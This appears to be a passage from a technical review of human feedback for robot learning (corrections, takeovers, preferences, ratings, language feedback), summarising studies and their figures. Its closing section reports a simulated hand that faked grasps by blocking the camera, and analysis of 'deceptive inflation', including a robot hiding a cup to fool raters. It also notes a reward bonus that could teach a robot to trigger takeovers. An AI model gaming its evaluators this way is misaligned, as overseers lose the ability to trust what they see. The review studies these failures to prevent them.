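The evidence is weaker still when the operator does nothing, because silence may not mean approval, as with a TAMER trainer who presses no key. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* because their robot followed paths fixed in advance, so they knew which attempts would have failed without correction. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts at putting coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm by hand when they thought it needed correcting.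 Without correction, 75% of the robot's attempts would have succeeded for half of the people and 25% for the other half.

People with the bad robot were more likely to withhold corrections it needed, and people with the good robot were more likely to make corrections it didn't need. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the good robot too much and the bad one too little. If this holds for other robots, a lack of corrections is an especially poor sign of approval early in training, when the robot still makes many mistakes.

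The experiment doesn't show why people held back. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it wasn't, so those with the bad robot may have become discouraged. They also had 48 failures to prevent, compared with 16 for the other group, and may have got tired.

### From DAgger to learning from interventions

A robot that only copies recordings of skilled people sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake. One small error can take it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more errors. If it goes wrong on one step in 1,000 and never recovers, it will spend an average of about five steps off course in a 100-step run. If it always recovered at once, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the average without recovery, but only doubles it with immediate recovery.

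DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. The program adds these answers to the training data, retrains the robot and repeats the process. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *BEE* that this assumes a human is always available. The expert also has to name the right action without being in control, which is awkward for tasks like steering.

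In HG-DAgger (2019), where HG stands for "human-gated", the operator decides when to take over. The robot then learns to copy what the operator did while in control. According to *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the operator's work and concentrates the data on situations where the robot has trouble. But the method doesn't use what the robot was doing before the takeover.

In *Learning from interventions* (2020), Spencer and colleagues proposed a method, developed further in 2022, that uses both takeovers and their absence to limit the values the robot can give its actions. Actions that nobody interrupted count as good enough, while those just before a takeover count as bad. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds that the method updates the policy in the whole region around each intervention, which fits people's expectation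 that a robot won't make the same mistake twice.

### Turning a takeover into preferences

A takeover can also supply pairwise comparisons, like the ones people make between clips. The table continues the gripper and cup example, with invented reward model scores.

| Moment | Distance from the cup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 cm | 1.5 |
| 3 seconds | 10 cm | 1.0 |
| 4 seconds, when the operator takes over | 5 cm | 0.2 |
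| 5 seconds, if the robot had carried on | 0 cm | −1.0 |
| 5 seconds, on the operator's path | 9 cm | 0.8 |

The takeover counts as a preference for the operator's path over the one it replaced. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that preference a probability of σ(0.8 − (−1.0)), or 86%. The takeover also suggests that things had been getting worse, so the position at 2 seconds is preferred to the one at 3 seconds (62%), and the position at 3 seconds to the one at 4 seconds (69%). Training would raise all three probabilities.

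The correction doesn't have to be perfect for either kind of comparison. The operator may have taken a clumsy detour, but that was still better than hitting the cup.

The comparisons between earlier moments depend on a riskier assumption. If the spoon is beside the cup, the gripper may have been making good progress until 3 seconds and only then gone off course. Preferring the position at 2 seconds would then teach the gripper to stay away from the spoon. The program could instead assume that the score rises to a peak and then falls until the takeover, and estimate when the peak occurred.

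In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested these possibilities using 876 corrections from the experiment with coloured shapes. They give the number of participants as 120, although the original study reports 60. They trained a separate model on each kind of preference, using a bell curve in place of the Bradley-Terry formula, and gave the models two tests.

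In the goal test, a model had to work out where on the table the shape belonged. The error is the divergence between the model's probabilities and a target centred on the right place, with 0 being a perfect match. In the forecasting test, a model had to predict how many seconds remained until the person took over. These are the results from the stage where they chose between versions of the models:

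| Preferences used for training | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, each as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over planned path, moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before the takeover over the next one | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Rising to a peak, then falling until the takeover | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The corrections were best for inferring the goal, and the moments before the takeover were best for forecasting, though the steadily falling version also did well at inferring goals. In the final comparison, a combination of the two best kinds had the lowest goal error, but it wasn't significantly better than either kind alone. Most results also held for people whose corrections the models hadn't seen.

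Both tests were easier than a real robot's job. The program used the true goals during training, so the models didn't have to infer them from corrections alone. Every run in the forecasting test ended in a takeover, so the test didn't show whether a model could predict that none was coming. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a robot with the learned scores, so we don't know whether these preferences lead to better behaviour.

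Comparing the paths also requires knowing what the robot would have done next, which was easy here because the paths were planned in advance. A policy that chooses a new action several times a second has no complete plan to compare with the correction, though a program can record the action the policy was about to take.

### Copying the correction

Copying works well only if people's corrections are good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of corrections from eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. The team compared every action with the actions of a separate, well-trained policy.

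After a typical corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best available action. For ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

These figures may be somewhat harsh on the people making corrections. They controlled the arm with a small joystick-like device that couldn't rotate the gripper, and they had to start from whatever awkward position the robot had reached. The reference policy may also have done the task differently. But differences in strategy can cause problems too. If half the corrections steer left of a cup and half steer right, a policy that learns the average will move the arm straight into it.

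Zhao and colleagues found that training with DAgger, which teaches a robot to copy an expert's actions, made their robot worse at plugging in a phone charger. Its success rate fell from 90.0% to 63.3%.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their program lightly copies the corrections and adds a small bonus to the reward for actions taken during a takeover. The robot otherwise learns from success at the task. They had to keep this bonus out of the value the program assigns to earlier situations, or the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to trigger a takeover and get the bonus.

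With the bonus method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. It never succeeded with a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. The bonus method also needed fewer takeovers during training (17 compared with 36).

### Treating the correction as a preference

OHP-RL, the method of Mo and colleagues, stores two actions whenever the operator is in control: the one the person took and the one the robot proposed at that moment. It then adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning:

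loss = β × (distance from the person's action − distance from the rejected action)

Suppose the person kept the gripper still when the robot proposed moving it 3 cm to the right. If the policy now proposes 2 cm, the part in brackets is 2 − 1 = 1. If it proposes 1 cm, the value falls to 1 − 2 = −1. Training therefore moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

The weight β depends on the situation. During training, the program estimates the long-term value of the person's action and of the action the policy would choose now, and aims for

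β = σ(value of the person's action − value of the policy's action)

β is 0.88 when the person's action is worth 2 more than the policy's, and 0.12 when the policy has improved so much that its own action is worth 2 more. A correction made early in training therefore loses influence once the robot has found a better action.

Mo and colleagues tested this with a Franka robot arm on three tasks. The table gives the success rates after training, with no human help. HG-DAgger copies corrections, HIL-SERL uses them as extra data for reinforcement learning, and SiLRI combines reinforcement learning with copying.

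| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The paper doesn't report the number of test attempts or operators. All the percentages are even, which would fit 50 attempts per task. In that case, the lead over SiLRI on the sandbag task would be a single attempt.

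Another test on the sandbag task gives better evidence for treating corrections as preferences. The operator only moved the arm away from danger, instead of guiding it towards the right path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. An action that only avoids danger is bad to copy, but it can still be better than what the robot was about to do.

The preferences weren't enough by themselves, though. Without reinforcement learning on task success, the robot pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts. With β fixed at 0.5, it succeeded in 76%, even though the learned β also averaged close to 0.5. The benefit of learning β apparently came from giving corrections more weight in some situations than in others.

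### Treating the correction as a constraint

A correction can also be reliable in one respect and not in another. Someone plugging in a charger may always raise the arm by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. BEE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, learns to predict both how a person would correct an action and how much such corrections vary for each joint. It then limits how far the policy can stray from the predicted correction:

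penalty = average over all joints of ((policy's action − predicted correction) / predicted spread)²

Suppose the policy differs from the predicted correction by 0.2 in each of two joints, and people's corrections have a spread of 0.2 in the first joint and 0.6 in the second. Dividing each difference by the spread and squaring the result gives a term of 1 for the first joint and 0.11 for the second, so the same difference counts nine times as much where people are more consistent. In recorded corrections for the charging task, the spread also varied by about a factor of three between joints. Reinforcement learning searches for the most successful action within the limits these terms set.

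The robot starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. BEE leaves this model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its output. Two other methods in the comparison, RLT and DSRL, work the same way. RLT also learns from human corrections, but DSRL doesn't use them.

| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
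| Plug in a phone charger (final phase) | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame (final phase) | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Each result comes from three rounds of 20 attempts. Every method had 90 training runs per real-world task and 45 for the simulated one. With about three times the training data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charging task, so some of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

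DSRL had no corrections to learn from, so its results can't show which use of corrections is best. A better test is to compare BEE with a version that gave every joint the same weight. That version did as well as the full method on the charging task but far worse with the snack packet, so the separate joint weights mattered on the task where the starting policy always failed.

A consistent correction can still be a bad one. If an operator always lifts the arm higher than necessary, BEE will hold the policy close to that habit. Zhao and colleagues describe a single human operator and leave multiple operators to future work. If one person always passes a cup on the left and another on the right, BEE could treat their corrections as unreliable even though each person is consistent.

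### Corrections in a larger system

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines corrections with much more data from robots working alone. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. People labelled each run as a success or failure, and a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, 80, the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so those ten actions have an advantage of +10.

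The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both, with the label as part of its input, and developers then run it with the label set to positive. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. The results from Teegavarapu and colleagues cast some doubt on that assumption, although Physical Intelligence's operators were experts and controlled the robot in a different way.

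The network evaluates the robot's own actions before a takeover like any others, so good moves made shortly before a mistake aren't automatically counted as bad.

For box assembly, the team collected 600 runs without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts. The team didn't train a version without the corrections, so we can't tell how much the corrections contributed.

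Human corrections weren't necessary for every task. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unassisted runs increased its output by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and two rounds of 600 unassisted runs brought its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it wouldn't have tried. Taking over is disruptive, and even experts can't use it to improve something as subtle as overall speed.

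### When operators step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while. All eight participants showed this pattern. The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not a person was intervening. Many methods assume instead that people take over as soon as the robot chooses a bad action.

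It is still hard to predict when people will intervene. A model based on recent progress identified 60.6% of the moments when people intervened, but people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. For a model based on the quality of single actions, the figures were 44.9% and 11.4%.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes an operator's delay in taking over as a threshold for accumulated error. Suppose a robot's errors in four successive seconds are 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the running totals are 1, 2, 4 and 7. A focused operator with a threshold of 2 takes over after two seconds, while a distracted one with a threshold of 6 takes over after four. A program that labels only the actions in the last second before the takeover as mistakes would label different actions in the two cases.

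Real operators can wait much longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a moving robot stopping. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. The mistake therefore came well before the takeover.

Even a short delay in taking over can matter when the robot moves fast. In simulated driving, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that delaying an expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%. The researchers imposed this delay, so the result doesn't show how long people take to notice a problem and react. None of the robot-training experiments above reports this reaction time separately from the time people deliberately wait.

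An operator's tolerance can also change as the robot improves. Wang and colleagues found that people were more sensitive to flawed behaviour from the good robot than from the bad one, at least when its movements were direct or made its goal obvious. Developers often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress, but the rate will understate the robot's improvement if operators become stricter. Intervention rates also depend on the setting. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), people intervened around 30% to 40% of the time, while operators training BEE controlled the robot for 12.2% of steps on the charging task and 65.3% on the cloth task.

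Nobody seems to have measured how closely operators agree on when to take over. As with live rewards, each person changes what the robot does next, so researchers would have to show several people the same recording of a failing robot. Each person would press a key when they would take over. Differences in their timing would show how much of the variation comes from the operators and how much from the robot's behaviour.

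Growing strictness raises the intervention rate, but fatigue lowers it. A tired operator may let small mistakes pass, and a program that treats the absence of a takeover as approval will then learn that these mistakes are acceptable. None of the training experiments above reports how takeovers changed over a working day. The records already contain the time of every takeover, but to measure the effect of fatigue, researchers would also need a robot whose policy stayed fixed. Otherwise, takeovers could drop because the robot had improved.

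### Where corrections are missing

Operators mostly correct visible, serious failures. Zhao and colleagues told their operators to take over when the robot was about to fail and couldn't recover by itself, so most corrections came when the charger, packet or cloth was about to reach its final position. On the charging task, one arm received almost no corrections. Zhao and colleagues warn that BEE's estimates of reliability are worse where corrections are sparse.

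Concentrating on these moments is efficient if the rest of the task already works. But a robot that is slow, or that handles a cup roughly without breaking it, may never prompt a takeover. Developers could ask operators to intervene for such flaws too, but this would mean more interruptions and probably more disagreement about when to intervene. An error the operator can't see would still leave the same record as a run in which nothing went wrong.

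## Experiments that test feedback formats against each other

Takeovers, timeline marks and choices between clips have all helped to train robots or game agents, but mostly on different tasks and with different learning algorithms. To find out whether one format works better than another, researchers have to try both on the same task. Even then, a format can do well on one measure and badly on another. Measures include how much feedback the agent needs, how well it does the task in the end, how quick or tiring the rating is, and whether the behaviour still works when conditions change.

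### Stars or pairs for cup-and-ball

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people teach a Pepper robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. Every session started from the same demonstration, which missed the cup, and ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts. The table is based on an assumed 15 people per group.

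| | Stars | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts until the first hit | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Average share of attempts that hit | 18% | 30% |
| Sessions that reached five hits in a row | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Average length of a session | 389 seconds | 432 seconds |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The difference in session length was not, and the gap in the third row could easily be chance. Teaching with pairs led to faster learning, but questionnaires on workload, usability and enjoyment showed no clear difference between the groups.

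The two groups also used different learning algorithms. The star program waited for ten ratings before changing the movement, while the pair program moved to the preferred attempt after every choice. To check whether this explained the result, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. In 30 runs of each algorithm, the star algorithm now had the higher share of hits, 25% against 19%. The advantage of pairs must therefore have come from the human feedback rather than from a better algorithm.

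One reason may be that people are less consistent with stars. Some said they first gave top ratings to near misses and later only to hits. Some of the loss may also come from the coarse scale, since people had only five grades, while the cameras gave the star algorithm an exact distance.

### Why equal numbers of labels are not equal effort

A star rating requires watching one attempt and a choice between two attempts requires watching both, so 80 attempts yield 80 ratings or 40 choices. Up to the first hit, people gave an average of 36 star ratings or about 9.5 choices. Choices were therefore nearly four times as efficient per judgment, but only about twice as efficient per attempt watched.

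Pairs have a smaller advantage when measured by human time. The pair group spent about 108 minutes teaching in total, and 12 robots reached five hits in a row, or one for every 9.0 minutes. The star group spent about 97 minutes and got 7 such robots, or one for every 13.9 minutes. Pairs therefore produced about 1.5 times as many of these robots per minute of teaching. This comparison uses five hits in a row instead of the first hit because the study reports time only for whole sessions.

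People spent much of each minute waiting for the robot to move and for an experimenter to steady the ball. Recorded clips would remove this wait, so thinking time would matter more. Other formats require work before the first label, such as teaching people to operate a robot arm.

### Scores out of ten or "good" and "bad"

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared two feedback formats that need only one clip per judgement. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers labelled each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The team repeated the first 100 clips as the last 100, without telling the workers, to measure how often people agreed with themselves.

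Scoring on the finer scale took almost no more time than choosing between two options. The whole task averaged 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes and 22 seconds with two options, or about nine seconds per clip in both groups.

| Answers counted as the same | Self-agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, "good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| Exactly the same score | 25.2% | 9% |
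| Scores at most 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores at most 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

The chance column assumes that people use every answer equally often. On that assumption, scores are at least as repeatable as "good" and "bad" if a difference of up to two points counts as agreement. But then a 4 and a 6 count as the same answer, even though a program that splits the scale at 5 would treat the 4 as criticism and the 6 as praise.

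Between the two halves, 27 of the 45 people giving scores changed their overall pattern of answers significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 using two labels. The people giving scores also differed more from one another.

Yu and colleagues then used TAMER to train a separate robot policy on each person's feedback, and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. Policies trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, performed slightly worse on average than policies trained on "good" and "bad" feedback. Scores did better only after the team applied a filter called STEADY.

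STEADY splits a person's scores into a high group and a low group that are as far apart as possible, then gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. If someone only gives scores between 6 and 10, splitting the scale at 5 would make every clip look good, but STEADY can treat that person's 6 as criticism. Policies trained with this method scored 4.22 points higher than those trained on two labels, on a scale from −50 to 14.

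The experiment shows that scores contain useful extra information, but that a developer can lose it by taking the scores at face value. The team developed the filter using the same data, and the two-label feedback had no comparable filter. A test with new raters and a new task would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Progress labels or subtask boundaries

For longer recordings, annotation speed can differ much more between formats. Mao and colleagues had five annotators label recordings of the towel-folding task in two ways. The annotators marked where each of eight subtasks began and ended, and separately labelled progress, regression or stagnation.

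An annotator finished 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when marking boundaries and 250 when giving three-way labels, or about 4.8 and 1.9 minutes per sample. The paper doesn't define "sample". If it means a whole episode, annotators spent almost five minutes marking the boundaries in a recording that averaged 74 seconds.

People probably have to rewind a lot to find the exact moment when flattening a towel turns into folding it, whereas a three-way label only requires them to judge direction. But human speed matters mainly for the first batch of labels, because a network trained on that batch could then label more than 400,000 samples in eight hours.

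The robot also succeeded more often with three-way labels, but the reward model's design changed too, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the labels.

### Typed suggestions or choices

Choosing between two clips doesn't let people explain what was wrong with the one they rejected. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) compared this format with one in which people watched a single recording and typed a suggestion, such as "move farther from the stove". The robot had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Ten people answered 20 questions in each format, and half of them started with the typed suggestions.

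The program represents recordings and sentences as vectors in a shared space. Adding the sentence's vector to the original recording's vector gives the vector of an imaginary, improved recording. The program gets several comparisons from one sentence. It treats the improved recording as preferred to the original, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that the person typed the most useful suggestion, so it ranks this improvement above those that other sentences would have produced.

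After every five answers, participants rated the recording that the program now considered best. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher when participants typed suggestions than when they chose between two recordings. Suggestions also took 11.3% less time on average, including the typing. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the time difference to people having to watch two recordings for each choice and hesitating when they were nearly equal. Nine of the ten participants found suggestions time-efficient, compared with one for choices. But eight found choices convenient, compared with six for suggestions.

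The language method started with a considerable advantage. Before anyone gave feedback, the team had trained it on 321 recordings and 496 sentences about the robot's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The study's instructions asked participants to consider these same things. The method would have been much worse at interpreting comments about something else, such as noise.

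This preparation also adds human time. If a choice takes 60 seconds, a suggestion takes about 53, saving roughly seven seconds. If each of the 321 recordings took one minute to make, it would take about 2,800 answers to offset the time spent recording. In practice, suggestions could offset it sooner by reducing the number of answers needed, and several users could share the same trained map.

Hirota and colleagues later tried choosing the most informative recordings to ask about. Ratings were somewhat higher than when recordings were chosen at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 32 recordings and 20 questions, random selection already covered much of what the recordings showed.

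### Every format as a choice from a set of options

The language program learns from the suggestions a person could have typed but didn't. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to almost every feedback format. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behaviour:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

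A higher β means the person picks the best option more reliably. At β = 0, the choice is random. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| What the person does | What the learner assumes the options were |
|---|---|
| Chooses between two clips | The two clips |
| Demonstrates the task | Every path the robot could have taken |
| Pushes the arm during a movement | Every push the person could have given |
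| Switches the robot off | Stopping now, or letting it carry on |
| Rewards or punishes | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |

Suppose a robot is about to knock over a glass, which has a reward of −2, while stopping has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person will switch the robot off. If the person does, the learner can infer that carrying on was probably bad.

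This view is appealing because it lets different kinds of feedback train one reward model. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner combines them by multiplying their probabilities. The choice of format can also be informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided that a gentle push would not be enough.

### What a learner loses by assuming the wrong thing

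The options a person chose between are known when the person compares two clips, but they have to be guessed when the person demonstrates a task or pushes the robot. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that the route to the left of a table is 2 points better than the route to the right, or 2 points worse. If a person could choose either route and steers the robot left, the learner should become 88% sure that left is better. A second demonstration to the left should make it 98% sure. But if the controls could not turn right, the person had no choice, and the learner should stay at 50%. If it wrongly assumed that both routes were available, it would grow more confident with each demonstration without learning anything about which route is better.

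This can happen with real controls, such as the joystick-like device that couldn't rotate a simulated arm's gripper. A learner that assumed the device could rotate the gripper would treat every correction as a preference for keeping the gripper's angle.

Misjudging β causes a different problem, which Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds. Learners did worst when they overestimated people's accuracy, while underestimating it did much less harm.

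A high β makes the learner treat the rater's mistakes as very unlikely. Suppose the learner starts undecided between two explanations, one in which clip A is 1 point better than clip B and one in which it is 1 point worse, and the rater clicks the wrong clip. The learner then assigns 73% probability to the wrong explanation if β = 1, and 99.3% if β = 5. If the rater never makes mistakes, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other reward at every value of β, so a low β mainly makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

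Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by first asking people to give feedback for a goal that the learner already knows. In their simulations, this took 20 pieces of feedback before the five used for learning, so calibration is worthwhile mainly if the same person will give feedback again or the same format will be reused. Calibration helped with some systematic errors, such as thinking only of immediate rewards, but not with excessive optimism about outcomes.

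They also tested the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. People were close to perfect at comparisons, so the choice of β hardly mattered for that format. For demonstrations, the estimated β led to better behaviour than the default of 1. The team had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the result doesn't show that demonstrations are generally the weaker format. The study measured the quality of the resulting behaviour, but not the time or mental effort each format required.

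### Six formats from simulated raters

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated the raters because testing many formats with people is expensive. A program with access to the true reward produced ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. Each description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions. The team used datasets of 10,000 clips or groups and trained agents in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

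The two description formats usually produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other formats matched or beat pairwise comparisons in several environments. When the team added errors to the feedback, descriptions held up better than ratings and comparisons.

Part of this advantage may come from the simulation. The descriptions give the average reward across the range of situations, which few people could state 10,000 times. The corrections and demonstrations came from expert agents, whereas human corrections often make things worse. At Yu and colleagues' nine seconds per score, 10,000 ratings would take 25 hours. If a demonstration took one minute, 10,000 would take 167 hours. The experiment helps show what each format could teach at its best, but not which format makes the best use of a rater's time.

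Simulated raters also follow the true reward more closely than people do. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs of clips where most of its human labellers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the interface displayed the rewards, whereas a simulated rater would have chosen the clip with the higher reward.

Metz and colleagues also found that the learned reward that best matched the true one did not reliably produce the best agent. In one environment, a simulated humanoid performed almost as well as an expert after training on rewards that matched the true ones poorly. Tests of feedback formats therefore need to train an agent and observe its behaviour.

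### Corrections against comparisons

Takeovers need an operator who is present and able to control the robot, while comparisons can use recordings and less skilled raters. Developers would want to know which is more useful per hour, but direct tests with people are hard to find. The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls one study of several feedback types a "rare example" and notes that even this one used only simulated raters.

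Larian, Belsare and colleagues studied a closely related question mathematically in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, using a grid of six squares. They measured how many possible reward functions remained after the learner had seen all the feedback of one type. Pairwise comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

An emergency stop only compares a path with the same path cut short, so it can't show that a different route would have been better. A correction compares two paths from the same starting point, while a pairwise comparison can use any two paths. Each correction is therefore also a possible comparison, and the full set of comparisons has to be at least as informative. (One sentence in the paper puts corrections ahead of comparisons, but its proofs and figures support the opposite order.)

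This ranking assumes that the learner gets every possible comparison, which no human could provide for a real task. It therefore doesn't rank one correction against one comparison. A single correction might be worth more, because the operator supplies a better path that the robot might never have found. The same paper points out that one demonstration implies many comparisons at once, so it can be very effective despite ranking lower.

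Researchers could test which format works better in practice by giving two groups the same robot and the same number of hours. One group would take over the robot when necessary, and the other would compare recordings. The hours would have to include the time operators spend watching without intervening.

### Using several formats together

Developers can combine feedback formats. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose which format to request, and it did best with demonstrations at first and comparisons later. A demonstration rules out many goals at once, and comparisons can then distinguish between those that remain.

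Ghosal and colleagues found that this order isn't always right, because comparisons can be more informative from the start if people make many mistakes. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the goal, whereas the learner can pick two clips whose comparison is sure to be useful. In the study with seven people, estimating β helped especially when the learner could choose between the two formats.

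*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined the three formats on real robot arms, with simulated and human users. The combined method learned people's tasks more accurately than methods that used demonstrations with only corrections or only preferences, particularly when the task was new or unexpected. This is good evidence that the formats can complement each other, but it doesn't show how much an extra minute spent on each would help.

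Combining more feedback formats does not always help. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of their six reward models, with and without giving more weight to the more certain ones. For a running robot, the combination matched the best single format, but for a walking robot it did no better than the average format and sometimes did worse. Averaging lets a poor reward model weaken the effect of a good one, and their early tests suggest that a few well-chosen formats work better than all six.

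### Which outcomes the studies measured

"Learning speed" in the table means how quickly behaviour improved as people gave more feedback.

| Study | Learning speed | Final behaviour | Rater time or workload | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindemith and colleagues | Attempts until first hit | Share of hits | Time and questionnaires | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No | Reward on the real robot | Time | No |
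| Mao and colleagues | No | Success rate, with different reward models | Samples per shift | No |
| Yang, Jun and colleagues | Ratings after every five answers | Participants' ratings | Time and survey | No |
| Metz and colleagues | No | Reward in simulation | No | No |

The last column matters because a robot could learn one successful movement from a feedback format without learning what the person wanted. Pepper, for example, learned a fixed arm movement while blindfolded, so a longer string might have caused robots from both groups to fail.

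*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) had people train a robot once with five demonstrations and once with a mixture of demonstrations and preferences, then tested the robot in a changed version of the training environment. To make the two methods comparable, the team chose amounts of feedback that, with a simulated user, brought the learned reward about equally close to the true one. A test for household robots could instead give each method the same amount of human time, then move the furniture before comparing the results.

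## When behaviour looks right to raters and is wrong

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) briefly describes using people's choices between clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Raters saw the scene from one camera, and in a flat image a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. When they chose clips of this false grasp, the reward model learned to score it highly, so the agent learned to repeat it. Placing the hand in front of an object is also much easier than closing fingers around it, so an agent learning by trial and error would probably discover the false grasp first.

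OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. OpenAI does not report how often the false grasp occurred before or after the change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the raters' single perspective, so more raters watching from the same angle probably wouldn't have helped.

### Hiding a failure or showing off a success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of an episode. They distinguish an episode's true value, G, from the value a rater would expect after seeing the visible part, G_obs. Training on the ratings maximises G_obs. The rater's mistake can go in either direction:

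overestimate = G_obs − G, if this is positive

underestimate = G − G_obs, if this is positive

The trained agent shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best possible agent, and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the best possible agent, but its true performance is worse because it gives up real value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

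Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard. The camera doesn't show the inside of the cupboard or the space behind the toaster. A cup in the cupboard is worth 10 points, and the robot loses points for the time it takes. If the cup is out of sight, the rater believes with probability p that it is in the cupboard.

| What the robot does | Time cost | True value | Expected by a trusting rater (p = 0.9) | Expected by a suspicious rater (p = 0.5) |
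|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the cup behind the toaster | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| Puts the cup in the cupboard | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Puts it in the cupboard, then reopens the door to show it | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

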